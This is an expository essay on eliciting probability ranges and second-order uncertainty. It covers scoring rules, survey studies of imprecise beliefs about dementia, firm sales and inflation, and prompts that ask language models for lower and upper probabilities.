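# Asking AI systems for probability ranges and second-order uncertainty about their own beliefs

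## What a single probability leaves out

People usually express how sure they are of an event as a point probability, a single number such as 70%. Weather services publish these numbers, household surveys collect them, and users now ask AI systems for them. A point probability gives the chance of the event but not how much evidence supports that estimate. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed fuller answers that would also convey this, such as a range of probabilities.

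Two forecasters can both say 50% for different reasons. One has tossed a coin thousands of times, seen heads about half the time, and gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads. The other gives Red a 50% chance of beating Blue in tonight's cup match, which cannot end in a draw, but he has heard of neither team. The first forecaster is indifferent between the outcomes because she has good grounds for holding them equally likely. The second is ignorant, with no grounds for favouring either team or for thinking them evenly matched. *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems: equal point probabilities could come from either state, and the reader has no way to tell which.

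In philosophers' terms, a single probability conveys the balance of evidence, meaning which way it leans, but leaves out its weight, meaning how much of it there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces the idea to John Maynard Keynes, who observed in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but adds weight in either case.

Defenders of single probabilities reasonably reply that the two forecasts differ in how they respond to new evidence. If the coin lands heads once more, the coin forecaster's 50% hardly moves. If Red wins tonight, the match forecaster could easily go to 60% for a rematch. So a full set of single probabilities, including those conditional on future evidence, does capture the weight of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but objects that it still gives no reason to prefer a bet on the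 coin to a bet on the match, a preference that many people have and that does not look foolish. *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin, 1988) makes the same objection using bets on tennis matches. On the strict view, two situations with the same probabilities and stakes call for the same decision, but Gärdenfors and Sahlin think some such pairs call for different ones. Also, a listener who hears only "50%" doesn't learn the conditional probabilities, so the report omits the weight of evidence even if the forecaster's full set of probabilities captures it.

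### Asking for one number

A language model writes text piece by piece, each time choosing among likely continuations. The easiest way to learn how confident it is in an answer is to ask for a percentage along with the answer. The model then writes something like "I am 80% confident that this answer is correct", which is called verbalized confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with three alternatives. Researchers can read the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, though companies often withhold these. They can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, which takes more computation. They can also interpret hedges such as "probably" in the model's answer.

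Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that a stated percentage may report an estimate that a separate method produced, or the model may produce the estimate as it writes the number. Someone typing a question into a chatbot normally gets the second kind, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that a stated 80% corresponds to anything else in the model.

For decades, survey interviewers asked people whether an event was "very likely", "fairly likely" or "not too likely", but two respondents might not mean the same thing by those words. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes the change to percent-chance questions from an economist's perspective. In the Survey of Economic Expectations, an American telephone survey that Manski designed with Jeff Dominitz, the interviewer first explained that answers had to be numbers from 0 to 100. For example,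 2 or 5 percent might mean "almost no chance", 45 or 55 percent a "pretty even chance", and 95 or 98 percent "almost certain". The interviewer then asked a practice question about the percent chance of rain tomorrow where the respondent lived, before moving on to the questions of interest, such as the chance of losing one's job in the next 12 months.

People mostly answer such questions in multiples of five. As Ulmer and colleagues note, listeners take a round number as approximate and a number like 52 as exact, so a machine that prints 52% can suggest a precision it does not have. Manski also cites psychologists who suspected that some respondents say 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", or that they have no idea. The match forecaster's 50 means this, but it looks the same on the questionnaire as the coin forecaster's.

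### Calibration and scoring

Two tools dominate the assessment of point probabilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the answers to which a model attaches 45%, about 45 in 100 should be right. Tao and colleagues measure departures from it with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight proportional to its size:

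$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. For example, a model might give 100 answers. It assigns a probability of 90% to 60 of them, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It assigns 60% to the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

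A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says 30% every morning is well calibrated, but the forecast doesn't show which days are more likely to be wet. Calibration also doesn't distinguish a 50% forecast for a coin toss from a 50% forecast for a football match between two unknown teams. If shirt colour is unrelated to a team's strength, the team in red wins about half of such matches, so someone who always says 50% is well calibrated without knowing anything about football.

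The other tool is the proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The rule is strictly proper if any other statement gives a worse expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

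Consider a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance and wonders whether to say 90% in order to sound decisive. By her own lights, the honest report costs her 0.3² = 0.09 with probability 0.7 and 0.7² = 0.49 with probability 0.3. Her expected penalty is 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. Saying 90% would cost 0.1² = 0.01 if it rains and 0.9² = 0.81 if it stays dry, for an expected penalty of 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25. The bolder claim does better on rainy days and loses more than that on dry ones. In general, for a belief $p$ and a report $r$,

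$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, which depends only on how uncertain she is. The term $(r-p)^2$ is the penalty for misreporting. Here it is 0.2² = 0.04, and it is zero only when she reports exactly what she believes.

Squaring the distance between report and outcome matters because an unsquared penalty would reward exaggeration. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, her expected unsquared penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do best to report 100%.

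Manski lists the conditions under which such rules encourage honesty. The respondent must care only about the expected score, be indifferent to risk, and be able to work out which report is best. Somebody must also check what happened, which survey researchers often cannot do. Even when these conditions hold, the Brier score does not distinguish between the two forecasters. A report of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so the coin forecaster and the match forecaster always get the same score. The guarantee of honesty also does not carry over in any simple way to ranges of probabilities.

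### Richer answers about one match

The match forecaster is in a state of imprecise belief, one that no single probability represents. He could convey it in several formats.

He might give a probability interval, a range for the chance that Red wins, such as 30% to 70%. Its ends are called the lower and upper probabilities. Yang and colleagues describe the lower probability as what the evidence certainly justifies and the upper as what someone could still defend. Red's interval determines Blue's, since Blue's upper probability is 100% minus Red's lower. If Red's interval were 20% to 60%, Blue's would be 40% to 80%. A point probability is an interval with no width. The vacuous interval, from 0% to 100%, rules nothing out.

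The ends of a probability interval can be understood as betting prices. Imagine a ticket that pays a dollar if Red wins. Someone whose probability is exactly 50% should buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price above, so at every price they should accept at least one side of the deal. Someone whose interval runs from 30% to 70% buys below 30 cents and sells above 70, but may decline to do either in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this freedom to decline as a main attraction of imprecise belief, because a person who suspends judgement ought to decline both sides. Those who prefer single numbers answer that 50% is already noncommittal. That seems reasonable when there are two outcomes, but less so in an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second, smaller tube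 of toothpaste from a bag, and no number stands out as the neutral probability that the next object will also be toothpaste.

Manski proposed letting survey respondents answer with either a single probability or a range. An answer of "0 to 100 percent" would express complete ignorance, "30 to 70 percent" partial ignorance, and "60 percent" ordinary uncertainty. He presumed that anyone who answered "50 percent" when they could have given a range would mean 50 percent.

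A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. It is usually pictured as a committee in the forecaster's head. One member gives Red a 30% chance of winning, another 45%, and another 70%, and the forecaster holds only what all of them agree on. The lowest and highest figures give the interval, but the set can also show how beliefs about different events are related. Suppose the members who give Red a higher chance of winning also give it a higher chance of scoring first. The set preserves that link, which would be lost if the forecaster gave separate intervals for winning and scoring first.

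A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over the possible values of an event's probability. It gives each candidate value a weight, so it shows whether 50% is a better guess than 35%, which the interval does not. The standard choice is the Beta distribution, whose density at a candidate probability $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ and whose mean is $a/(a+b)$. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to describe how reliable a model is in a given field, since its shape can range from diffuse to highly concentrated.

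Setting $a = b = 2$ would suit the match forecaster. The distribution has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, with about 57% of its weight between 30% and 70%. For a coin with 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, $a = b = 5001$ gives the same mean with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Reporting only the mean would therefore hide the difference between the two distributions, which affects how each forecaster should update. One more success adds 1 to $a$, which raises the match forecaster's mean to 60% and leaves the coin forecaster's at 50% to two decimal places.

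Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026), in *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, write $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Y})$ for the set of all distributions over the outcomes $\mathcal{Y}$, and $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Y}))$ for the set of second-order distributions. An ordinary forecast is one member of $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Y})$. A credal set is an unweighted collection of members, and a second-order distribution assigns weights to them.

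### Ranges for quantities, and unclear questions

Forecasters also give a different kind of range, an interval for a quantity. This is a range for an unknown number, such as next year's income, together with the probability that the range contains the number. It can be wide even when the forecaster has little doubt about the probabilities. The coin forecaster can say that 100 tosses will bring between 40 and 60 heads with a probability of about 96%, and that figure is precise because she calculates it from a chance she knows well. The width of her range reflects first-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what will happen, whereas second-order uncertainty is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

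The household income questions that Manski describes are first-order in the same way. Respondents named the lowest and highest incomes they thought possible for the coming year. The interviewer used these to choose four amounts and asked for the percent chance that income would fall below each. The researchers used the curve formed by the four percentages to estimate the median and spread of each respondent's expected income. This gives much more information than a single number, but each of the four answers is still a point probability. A respondent would express second-order uncertainty by saying that the chance of earning less than $40,000 is between 10% and 30%.

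The word "ambiguity" is also likely to cause confusion. In decision theory it means not knowing the odds, and Manski traces the term to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work. The match is ambiguous in this sense, while the coin is merely risky. Ambiguity attitude is how far someone avoids or seeks bets with unknown odds, which is a matter of taste and distinct from what the person believes.

Machine-learning papers often call a question "ambiguous" when it has several valid readings, but "unclear" is a safer word. Yang and colleagues give the example of which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with England, Wales, the United Kingdom and India as the options. England and Wales hosted it jointly, and both belong to the United Kingdom, so three of the four answers are defensible. A model that spreads its confidence over those three may know every relevant fact. A better-worded question would narrow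 the spread, but more evidence about cricket would not. In the match example, the question is clear, but the forecaster lacks information about the teams.

### Honesty and usefulness

Whether a richer report is better than a single number depends on what the report is for. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a weather forecast can be good: consistency with the forecaster's judgement, quality (how well it matches what happens), and value to the people who act on it. Two tests for richer reports follow from this scheme.

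Honesty, which corresponds to Murphy's consistency, means that the report matches what the system believes. Outsiders find this hard to check even in people. Brooks and Doswell (1996), for example, could not assess consistency by comparing weather forecasts with observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the belief, the believer's introspective access to it, and the answer a questioner draws out, which may not match. A language model's "30% to 70%" could go wrong at any of these points, and what should count as the model's belief is an open question. Calibration is evidence about quality, but it does not settle whether a report is honest, because a forecaster may sincerely report a mistaken belief.

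Reporting uncertainty about a probability is useful if it leads to better decisions. A bettor who must choose now and wants at least a 60% chance will turn down both the coin and the match, since each has a 50% chance, and the extra information won't change that decision. But it helps a bettor who can first pay a scout for a report on the teams, because the scout might change the match forecast a lot, while further study won't change the forecast for the coin.

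Whether a range honestly reports a belief and whether it helps a decision-maker are separate questions. A forecaster who knows nothing and answers "0% to 100%" is honest but gives the decision-maker little beyond a warning. A system that has learned to give wide ranges on the kinds of question it tends to get wrong might serve its users well, even if those ranges didn't match anything it could be said to believe.

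## How household and firm surveys ask for probability ranges

Economists have mainly used two methods to try Manski's idea of letting survey respondents answer with a range. In a survey of older Americans, interviewers asked for a single probability of developing dementia, then asked how the respondent had meant it. In a German business survey, managers giving the probability that their sales would rise could choose from the start between a single number and a range. Almost half of the Americans held an imprecise belief, while the managers gave ranges in roughly a quarter of their answers. The difference in method probably explains part of that gap, but the surveys also differ in topic, country and type of respondent.

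### Following up on a point answer

The Health and Retirement Study interviews Americans aged 50 and over every two years, and its interviewers routinely ask for the percent chance of events such as losing a job or living to 75. For the 2016 round, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari designed a short extra set of questions on dementia and long-term care. *Precise or imprecise probabilities?* (2022) reports the results. The economists chose dementia because laypeople have little information about their risk of it. Online calculators estimate a person's risk of heart disease or breast cancer, but nothing comparable existed for dementia. None of the respondents lived in a nursing home or had a dementia diagnosis. The economists analyzed responses from 1,255 people, after dropping 38 whose answers made no logical sense.

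The interviewer described dementia as a decline in mental ability severe enough to interfere with daily life, and asked for the percent chance, from 0 to 100, that the respondent would develop it at some point. The interviewer then said that people sometimes give exact answers and sometimes round or approximate, and asked which the respondent had done. Respondents who said "exact" moved on to the next topic. The interviewer asked those who said they had rounded to give the chance again without rounding, and told them that if they were uncertain they could give a range, such as "less than 20 percent" or "between 30 and 40 percent". A respondent who first said 40% might now say 38%, or 30% to 50%.

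Some people gave a range without being asked for one. The interviewer recorded the range and then asked which single number they would give if they had to, whereas in the standard survey the interviewer would have asked them to convert the range into a single number. The interviewer also asked people who said "don't know" whether they felt uncertain about the chances or meant something else. Those who felt uncertain could then give a range.

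Giustinelli and colleagues sorted the respondents into three groups based on their answers. "Exact" respondents stood by their first number. "Rounded" respondents admitted to rounding and then gave another point probability, which could be the same number. "Imprecise" respondents either gave a range at some stage or could not name a chance because they felt unsure of it.

| First answer | Respondents | Exact | Rounded | Imprecise | Unclassified |
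|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,255 | 34.8% | 14.3% | 46.5% | 4.4% |
| 0% | 206 | 73.3% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 233 | 27.9% | 23.6% | 47.6% | 0.9% |
| Anything else | 816 | 27.1% | 13.2% | 53.9% | 5.8% |

Forty-nine percent of respondents held a precise belief, and about 30% of those had rounded it at first. The ranges respondents gave had a median width of 20 percentage points. Almost a third were no wider than 10 points. At least a tenth were 80 points wide or more, but only 2% of the people who gave ranges chose the full interval from 0% to 100%. Half of the ranges started at 0%.

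A second set of questions, about long-term care, gives some evidence that the ranges reflect missing information. Interviewers asked some respondents for their chance of buying long-term care insurance, and 42% gave imprecise answers. They asked the others for their chance of entering a nursing home, and 46% gave imprecise answers. The interviewers later repeated the question, telling respondents to suppose first that they knew they would not develop dementia, and then that they knew they would. For insurance, the imprecise share fell to 25% in the scenario without dementia and 17% in the scenario with it. For nursing homes, it fell to 27% and 25%. If people gave ranges out of habit, or because they disliked committing to numbers, the hypothetical information should have made little difference.

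Fatigue could explain some of the drop, since respondents had by then learned that answering "exact" ends the questioning sooner. But there was no sign of fatigue on the dementia question, which came after the first care question and drew at least as many imprecise answers. Confusion doesn't seem to explain the ranges. More educated people were less likely to round and more likely to give a range, and a measure of cognitive ability was not significantly associated with the type of answer.

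### What the first answer meant

Several researchers had suspected that people don't always mean 0, 50 and 100 literally. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin proposed that some people say 50% when they have no idea. The economist Robert Willis and his co-authors conjectured that people have in mind a distribution over the probability and, perhaps for simplicity, report whichever of 0, 50 and 100 is closest to its peak. If so, many answers of 0% should be heavily rounded. The dementia results suggest otherwise, since almost three quarters of the people who answered 0% said they meant exactly that.

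The results also gave little support to the "no idea" hypothesis. If it were right, people who said 50% should have been unusually ready to switch to a range, and their ranges unusually wide. But 48% of them were imprecise, compared with 54% of those who said something other than 0% or 50%. The second group includes everyone who first answered with a range or "don't know", and without them the two shares are about equal. The median range was 20 points wide in both groups. An answer of 50% therefore often hid an imprecise belief, as did other answers such as 30%.

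More surprisingly, of the 442 respondents who gave a number and then a range, 31% gave a range that did not contain their own number. For about half of these, the number was more than 10 points outside the range, as when someone says 50% and then 20% to 35%. The first answer fell outside 39% of the ranges up to 10 points wide, and even outside 23% of those wider than 20 points. The order of the questions seems to matter, since more than 90% of the 78 people who gave a range first and then had to pick a number picked one inside it.

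Giustinelli and colleagues treat the later answer as the person's true belief and the first as a quick, error-prone version of it. On this reading, first answers tend to be too high when the true probability is small and too low when it is large. The economists call this assumption reasonable but acknowledge that they cannot observe what respondents were thinking. The follow-up may instead have made people think again and form a new belief, or form one for the first time. The range would then be sincere, but the earlier number would not have been a mistake.

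### Predicting who buys insurance

Economists use survey probabilities to predict behaviour, and misreading an answer can spoil the prediction. Giustinelli and colleagues illustrate this with a model of long-term care insurance. A woman can buy cover now or risk paying for care later. Let $L$ be the utility she loses by paying for insurance if she stays free of dementia, and $G$ the utility she gains from being insured if she develops it. With a precise probability $p$ of dementia, she does better on average by buying if $pG \geq (1-p)L$, or equivalently if

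$$p \geq P^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Suppose she cares only about money, insurance costs $30,000, and care without insurance costs $100,000. Then $L$ is $30,000, $G$ is $70,000, and the threshold $P^*$ is 30%. If her probability is exactly 20%, she should not buy insurance.

Now suppose she said 20% at first but gives a range of 10% to 40% after the follow-up. Her choice depends on how she deals with ambiguity. Under maximin, she judges each option by its worst case, which here is a 40% chance of dementia. That is above the threshold, so she buys. Under minimax regret, she picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. In this model, that means comparing the midpoint of her range, 25%, with the 30% threshold, so she does not buy. A researcher who relied on her first answer would predict that she does not buy, which is correct under minimax regret but wrong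 under maximin.

For some people, the first answer leads to the wrong prediction under both rules. Suppose a man says 35% and then gives a range of 10% to 20%. His first answer is above the threshold, so a researcher relying on it predicts a purchase. But his whole range is below the threshold, so he would not buy under either rule. Such cases may not be rare, since almost a third of the ranges excluded the first answer.

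The survey data fit this argument but are too noisy to establish it. Among 510 uninsured respondents, each additional point in the stated chance of dementia was associated with 0.08 additional points in the stated chance of buying insurance (standard error 0.05). The estimate was 0.15 (0.06) for people with precise beliefs and −0.02 (0.08) for people with imprecise ones, whose first answers were thus almost unrelated to their stated chance of buying. When the economists replaced those first answers with the upper ends of the ranges, the estimates rose to between 0.12 and 0.19, depending on how they treated people who also gave a range for insurance. With midpoints, the estimates were between 0.08 and 0.12. The standard errors, of 0.07 to 0.10, are too large to show which rule people follow, and respondents may not carry out their stated plans.

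### Inferring rounding from a pattern of answers

Most surveys have no follow-up questions, so researchers must infer rounding from the answers alone. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed using all of a person's answers to work out how that person rounds. A single answer of 70% could be exact or rounded. If the same person answers 35% to another question on a similar subject, they evidently use multiples of five, and a researcher can take the 70% to mean anything from 67.5% to 72.5%. If their other answers are 20%, 40% and 90%, they seem to use multiples of ten, and the 70% could mean anything from 65% to 75%.

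*Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) refined Manski and Molinari's method using Health and Retirement Study answers from 2002 to 2014. People's rounding habits were stable from one round of interviews to the next, but few people rounded evenly across the scale. About half gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, so they might distinguish 2% from 5% but not 52% from 55%. Only about 5% did the reverse. The refined method therefore infers one rounding habit for the middle of the scale (25 to 75) and another for the two ends, separately for questions on health, personal finances and the wider economy.

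These inferred intervals describe the researcher's uncertainty about what the respondent meant, so they differ from the probability intervals that respondents state themselves. Someone who believes the chance is exactly 72% but says 70% for convenience has a precise belief, even though the researcher assigns it an interval. Manski and Molinari suggested that people might round either to keep communication simple or to convey partial knowledge, and researchers can't tell which from the pattern of answers.

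The inferred intervals may also be too narrow. In *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (2016), the economist Fabian Gouret looked for larger errors by checking whether answers to the Survey of Economic Expectations, the telephone survey that Manski designed with Dominitz, were consistent. Interviewers asked for the lowest and highest amounts that $1,000 in a stock fund might be worth in a year, and then for the percent chance that it would be worth more than various amounts. If a respondent answers $950 and $1,150, the interviewer first asks about $900, and the chance of exceeding it should be close to 100%. An answer of 50% would differ from that by about 50 points, which is too much to be explained by rounding to the nearest ten.

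Gouret allowed for people who use "lowest possible" loosely to mean unlikely, and still found that most answers of 50% were grossly rounded in questions about the stock market, respondents' own income and their future Social Security benefits. Many answers at other multiples of ten were too. The dementia study was more favourable to 50% answers, since 28% of the people who gave one called it exact. The two studies had different subjects and also tested for rounding differently. The dementia interviewers asked people whether they had rounded, while Gouret checked whether each respondent's answers were consistent with one another. A person can sincerely call a number exact even if it conflicts with an earlier answer. An inconsistency could also come from misunderstanding a question, in which case it would reveal little about the precision of the belief.

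### Why people say they round

In *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, Dovern and Glas (2025) asked people why they give round probabilities, using a monthly household survey run by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Respondents divide 100% among ranges of inflation for the next twelve months. In July 2024, 92% of the 2,972 households studied used only multiples of five, and 71% used only multiples of ten. Almost all of them therefore qualified for a new question about their main reason for rounding, and 2,174 households answered it.

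The most common reason for giving round numbers, which 41% chose, was that they were the respondents' actual expectations. Another 24% wanted to simplify their answer, and 14% said they had been uncertain about it. Smaller groups wanted to save time or were unfamiliar with inflation or probability. People who had rounded most coarsely, by putting all the probability on one range or splitting it 50-50 between two, were only slightly more likely to cite uncertainty (16%, compared with 13% of the others).

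Some economists measure public uncertainty by counting round numbers in survey answers. Dovern and Glas found that households that rounded more also spread their probabilities over a wider range of inflation rates, as these measures assume. But households that said they rounded because they were uncertain had no wider a spread than other rounders, which is a problem for these measures.

However, the spread measures first-order uncertainty, and a household can be sure of its probabilities while spreading them widely. The comparison is therefore little evidence of whether people who round have imprecise beliefs. The list of reasons doesn't settle that either, because it didn't include "I only had a rough range in mind", and people with only a rough range might have picked any of the three leading answers. Dovern and Glas warn that people may not know why they round, or may defend a number afterwards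 by calling it their real expectation.

They also note that their 41% is close to the 49% of respondents in the dementia survey who had precise beliefs. The 35% who called their first answer exact are a better comparison, because the 49% includes people who said they had rounded.

Experiments can get around the limits of self-report. McMahon, Petersen and Rholes (2026) collected more than 17,000 inflation forecasts from people paid for accuracy, varying the simulated economy's volatility and how its central bank communicated. Both more complex conditions and finding the task complex made people more uncertain and more likely to round. Uncertainty and rounding therefore have a common cause, even if few people would say they round because they are uncertain.

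### Letting firms choose the format

The ifo Institute, a German economic research institute, has surveyed businesses since 1949. In 2013 it added a quarterly set of questions for manufacturers. Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) had proposed these questions and analyse them in *Uncertainty is More Than Risk*. At the start of each quarter, a manager gives the probability that the firm's sales will increase that quarter. The online form has one line for a single percentage, another for a lower and an upper percentage, and a box for "don't know". The instructions allow either a single probability or a range.

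Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (2022) explain in later slides on the survey why the question is about a yes-or-no event. Someone who follows the standard theory may be unsure whether the chance of a sales increase is 40% or 60%. But if she thinks the two are equally likely, she averages them and reports 50%, since only the average matters in the theory for a yes-or-no event. A range therefore suggests that the manager is not thinking in terms of a single probability. If the question had been about the size of the increase, a range could have expressed ordinary uncertainty about the amount.

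The 2020 analysis covers 4,646 answers from 569 firms between 2013 and 2017. Managers expressed certainty in 18% of the answers, giving 0% or 100%. Another 59% of the answers were single probabilities in between, and 23% were ranges, so ranges made up 28% of the uncertain answers. The ranges were 17 percentage points wide on average. Of the 422 firms that answered at least five times, 76% gave a range at least once.

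That last figure is only slightly below what chance would produce. If every firm had a 28% chance of giving a range each quarter, independently of its earlier answers, about 81% of firms would have given at least one range in five quarters. The shortfall means that firms differ in how readily they use ranges, or tend to stick with one format for a while. A firm that had just given a range gave another the next quarter 45% of the time, compared with 19% for a firm that had just given a point. But more than half of the firms that gave a range went back to a point the next quarter, so the choice is not a fixed trait.

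Managers seem to use ranges when the outlook is unclear. Ranges were most common when a firm forecast almost no change in its sales, because it is then hardest to say whether sales will rise or fall. They also became more common in 2015, especially among large firms and exporters, when Greece nearly defaulted on its debts and financial markets were unsettled. In a separate survey in 2018, nearly two thirds of firms said they would choose a range when they expected an unusual quarter. Lack of sophistication doesn't explain the pattern, since statistical analysis was important to planning at 64% of the firms that often gave ranges and 59% of those that never did.

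However, about 40% of firms also gave caution as a reason for giving a range. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that a range can then reflect what the firm is trying to achieve as well as what it believes. A manager may give a range just to avoid being held to a number, and distinguishing this from uncertainty requires evidence from choices, such as bets.

Managers who gave ranges forecast no better than those who gave single probabilities. Both kinds of answer were badly calibrated in much the same way. For both point answers and the midpoints of ranges, sales rose more than 40% of the time when managers had put the chance near zero, and the frequency was only about 3.5 points higher for each additional 10 points of stated probability. The ranges were not wide enough to cover the error at the pessimistic end, where sales rose more often than even the upper probabilities implied. Managers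 who gave ranges were right to signal that they were unsure, but they underestimated how far off they could be.

The economist Andreas Fuster, in *Discussion of “Uncertainty is More Than Risk”* (2022), concluded from these results that if most managers are content with a single number, and if ranges have similar midpoints and similar errors, then surveys that ask only for single numbers miss little, at least on familiar events. As a tougher test, he proposed checking whether a firm that gives a range later behaves differently from one that gives the midpoint as a single number. That seems the right test, because the calibration of the midpoints can't show whether the width of a range is informative. A firm that answers "30% to 70%" may postpone an investment that a firm answering "50%" would make, even if sales rise equally often for both.

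Fuster also suspected that ranges were fairly rare because managers know their own sales well. He pointed to the dementia study, where about half of the respondents gave imprecise answers, and suggested asking firms about more remote events such as inflation.

### The same choice for households

*Inflation Uncertainty* (Bachmann, Carstensen and Schneider, 2019) reports on a Bundesbank online household survey that told respondents inflation stood at 2.0% and asked for the chance that it would increase over the next twelve months. Respondents first chose whether to give a single probability or a range, then filled in the numbers.

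Of the 1,407 respondents left after the economists removed implausible answers, 23.1% gave a range, about the same as the 23% of all answers among the firms. If familiarity keeps the number of ranges down, as Fuster suggests, households should give more ranges than firms, because most have far less reason to follow inflation than a manager has to follow sales. The results for households with less extreme views fit this better, since close to half gave a range, well above the 28% for uncertain firms. The overall household figure is lower because many households were nearly certain that inflation would rise, and they mostly gave a single number.

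The pattern of who gave ranges is consistent with the other surveys. Ranges were more common among people with more education (26% of those with at least the German university-entrance qualification, compared with about 20% of those with less schooling) and among people with higher incomes. Respondents who found the survey difficult were no more likely to give a range. Part-time workers gave ranges more often than full-time workers (30% compared with 20%), which may be because their lives are less secure. Because each person answered only once, the survey can't show whether individuals switch between formats as firms do.

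Although ranges were common in the middle of the scale, many people gave a single answer of 50%. Manski had presumed that anyone who says 50% when a range is available means 50%. These respondents may have meant it, since 50% is a sensible answer for someone who thinks inflation is as likely to rise as not. But they may also have decided to give a single number before thinking about which one, and then used 50% in the loose sense of "fifty-fifty". Researchers can't distinguish between the two without a follow-up question.

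### A follow-up or a free choice

The ifo figure of 28% and the dementia figure of 46.5% aren't directly comparable, because the first excludes respondents who were certain and the second includes them. Excluding those who gave 0% or 100% and called it exact raises the dementia figure to about 53%, nearly twice the ifo figure. The household inflation question, which let respondents choose the format, came close to 50%, excluding those who were nearly certain. So the design alone can't explain why the managers gave so few ranges, and their familiarity with their own sales remains a plausible reason.

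The designs differ more clearly in how they handle an answer of 50%. On the inflation question, people who chose to give a single number could say 50% without being asked a follow-up, and many did. In the dementia study, the interviewer did follow up, and nearly half of the people who had said 50% turned out to have an imprecise belief. The two questions cover different topics, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with some people giving a convenient number for an imprecise belief when they can choose how to answer.

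People in the dementia interviews were also much more likely to give a range when explicitly invited to. Only a handful volunteered one on the first question about long-term care. On the dementia question, after they had heard that ranges were acceptable, 6.5% did. Once the interviewer had asked about rounding and offered a range, the share with imprecise beliefs was over 40% on each question. Single-number answers in an ordinary survey are therefore poor evidence that respondents have precise beliefs.

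A follow-up question also preserves the first answer, which researchers can compare with decades of earlier data, and it separates people who round a precise belief from people who don't have one. Letting respondents choose the format does neither. The German managers also favoured multiples of five and ten, and nobody asked them whether a plain "70%" was exact.

But a follow-up takes more interview time, and it can make beliefs seem either more or less precise than they are. Only people who admit to rounding are offered a range, so someone with a vague belief who says "exact" to finish sooner is counted as precise. And an interviewer who questions a number and then mentions uncertainty may lead people to doubt a belief they were content with. Giustinelli and colleagues tried to keep the wording neutral, and they suggest randomly assigning respondents to one design or the other to measure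 the effect directly. They did not do this because it would have left fewer respondents for each version.

They also leave open whether survey designers should seek the quick answer or the considered one. The considered answer may better predict decisions that people think over for months, such as buying insurance. For impulsive decisions, the first number that comes to mind could be more predictive, even if people would revise it a minute later.

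## Asking a language model for a lower and an upper probability

Researchers can ask language models for a range, as they do with survey respondents. In the most direct test of this, in 2026, Yang and colleagues asked models for a lower and an upper probability for each possible answer to a question, and compared the results with plain verbalized confidence. The intervals were better at separating right answers from wrong ones for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made almost no difference for OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers did not check whether the bounds were accurate.

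### Four prompts

Yang and colleagues wrote four prompts, and in each they ask the model about every candidate answer, not only the one it rates most likely. In multiple-choice questions, the candidates are the listed options. For open-ended questions, the model first lists the answers that could be correct under reasonable readings of the question.

With the betting prompt, the model gives the highest price, between $0.00 and $1.00, that it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if a given answer is correct. The prices must sum to exactly $1.00. This rule follows Bruno de Finetti's view of probabilities as fair betting prices. It makes sense when exactly one answer can win, because someone who pays $1.10 for a full set of tickets is then sure to lose 10 cents. But the prompt is meant for unclear questions, where more than one answer may be correct. If the question is who hosted the 2019 Cricket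 World Cup, the tickets for England, Wales and the United Kingdom could all pay out, so a full set might be worth $3. The prices are therefore better understood as shares of the model's confidence. Yang and colleagues summarize them by their entropy, which is zero when the whole dollar goes to one answer and highest when all the prices are equal.

With the interval prompt, the model gives two numbers for each answer. The lower probability is "the smallest probability you consider plausible" and the upper is "the largest probability you consider defensible". The lower probabilities must not sum to more than 1.

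With the pooling prompt, the user asks several models, or one model several times, for a single probability per answer. The lowest and highest figures for each answer become its bounds, as in a credal set. Yang and colleagues treat repeated runs of one model as distinct beliefs, which is debatable. If a model gives 80% every time, the interval has zero width, even if the model has little information about the question.

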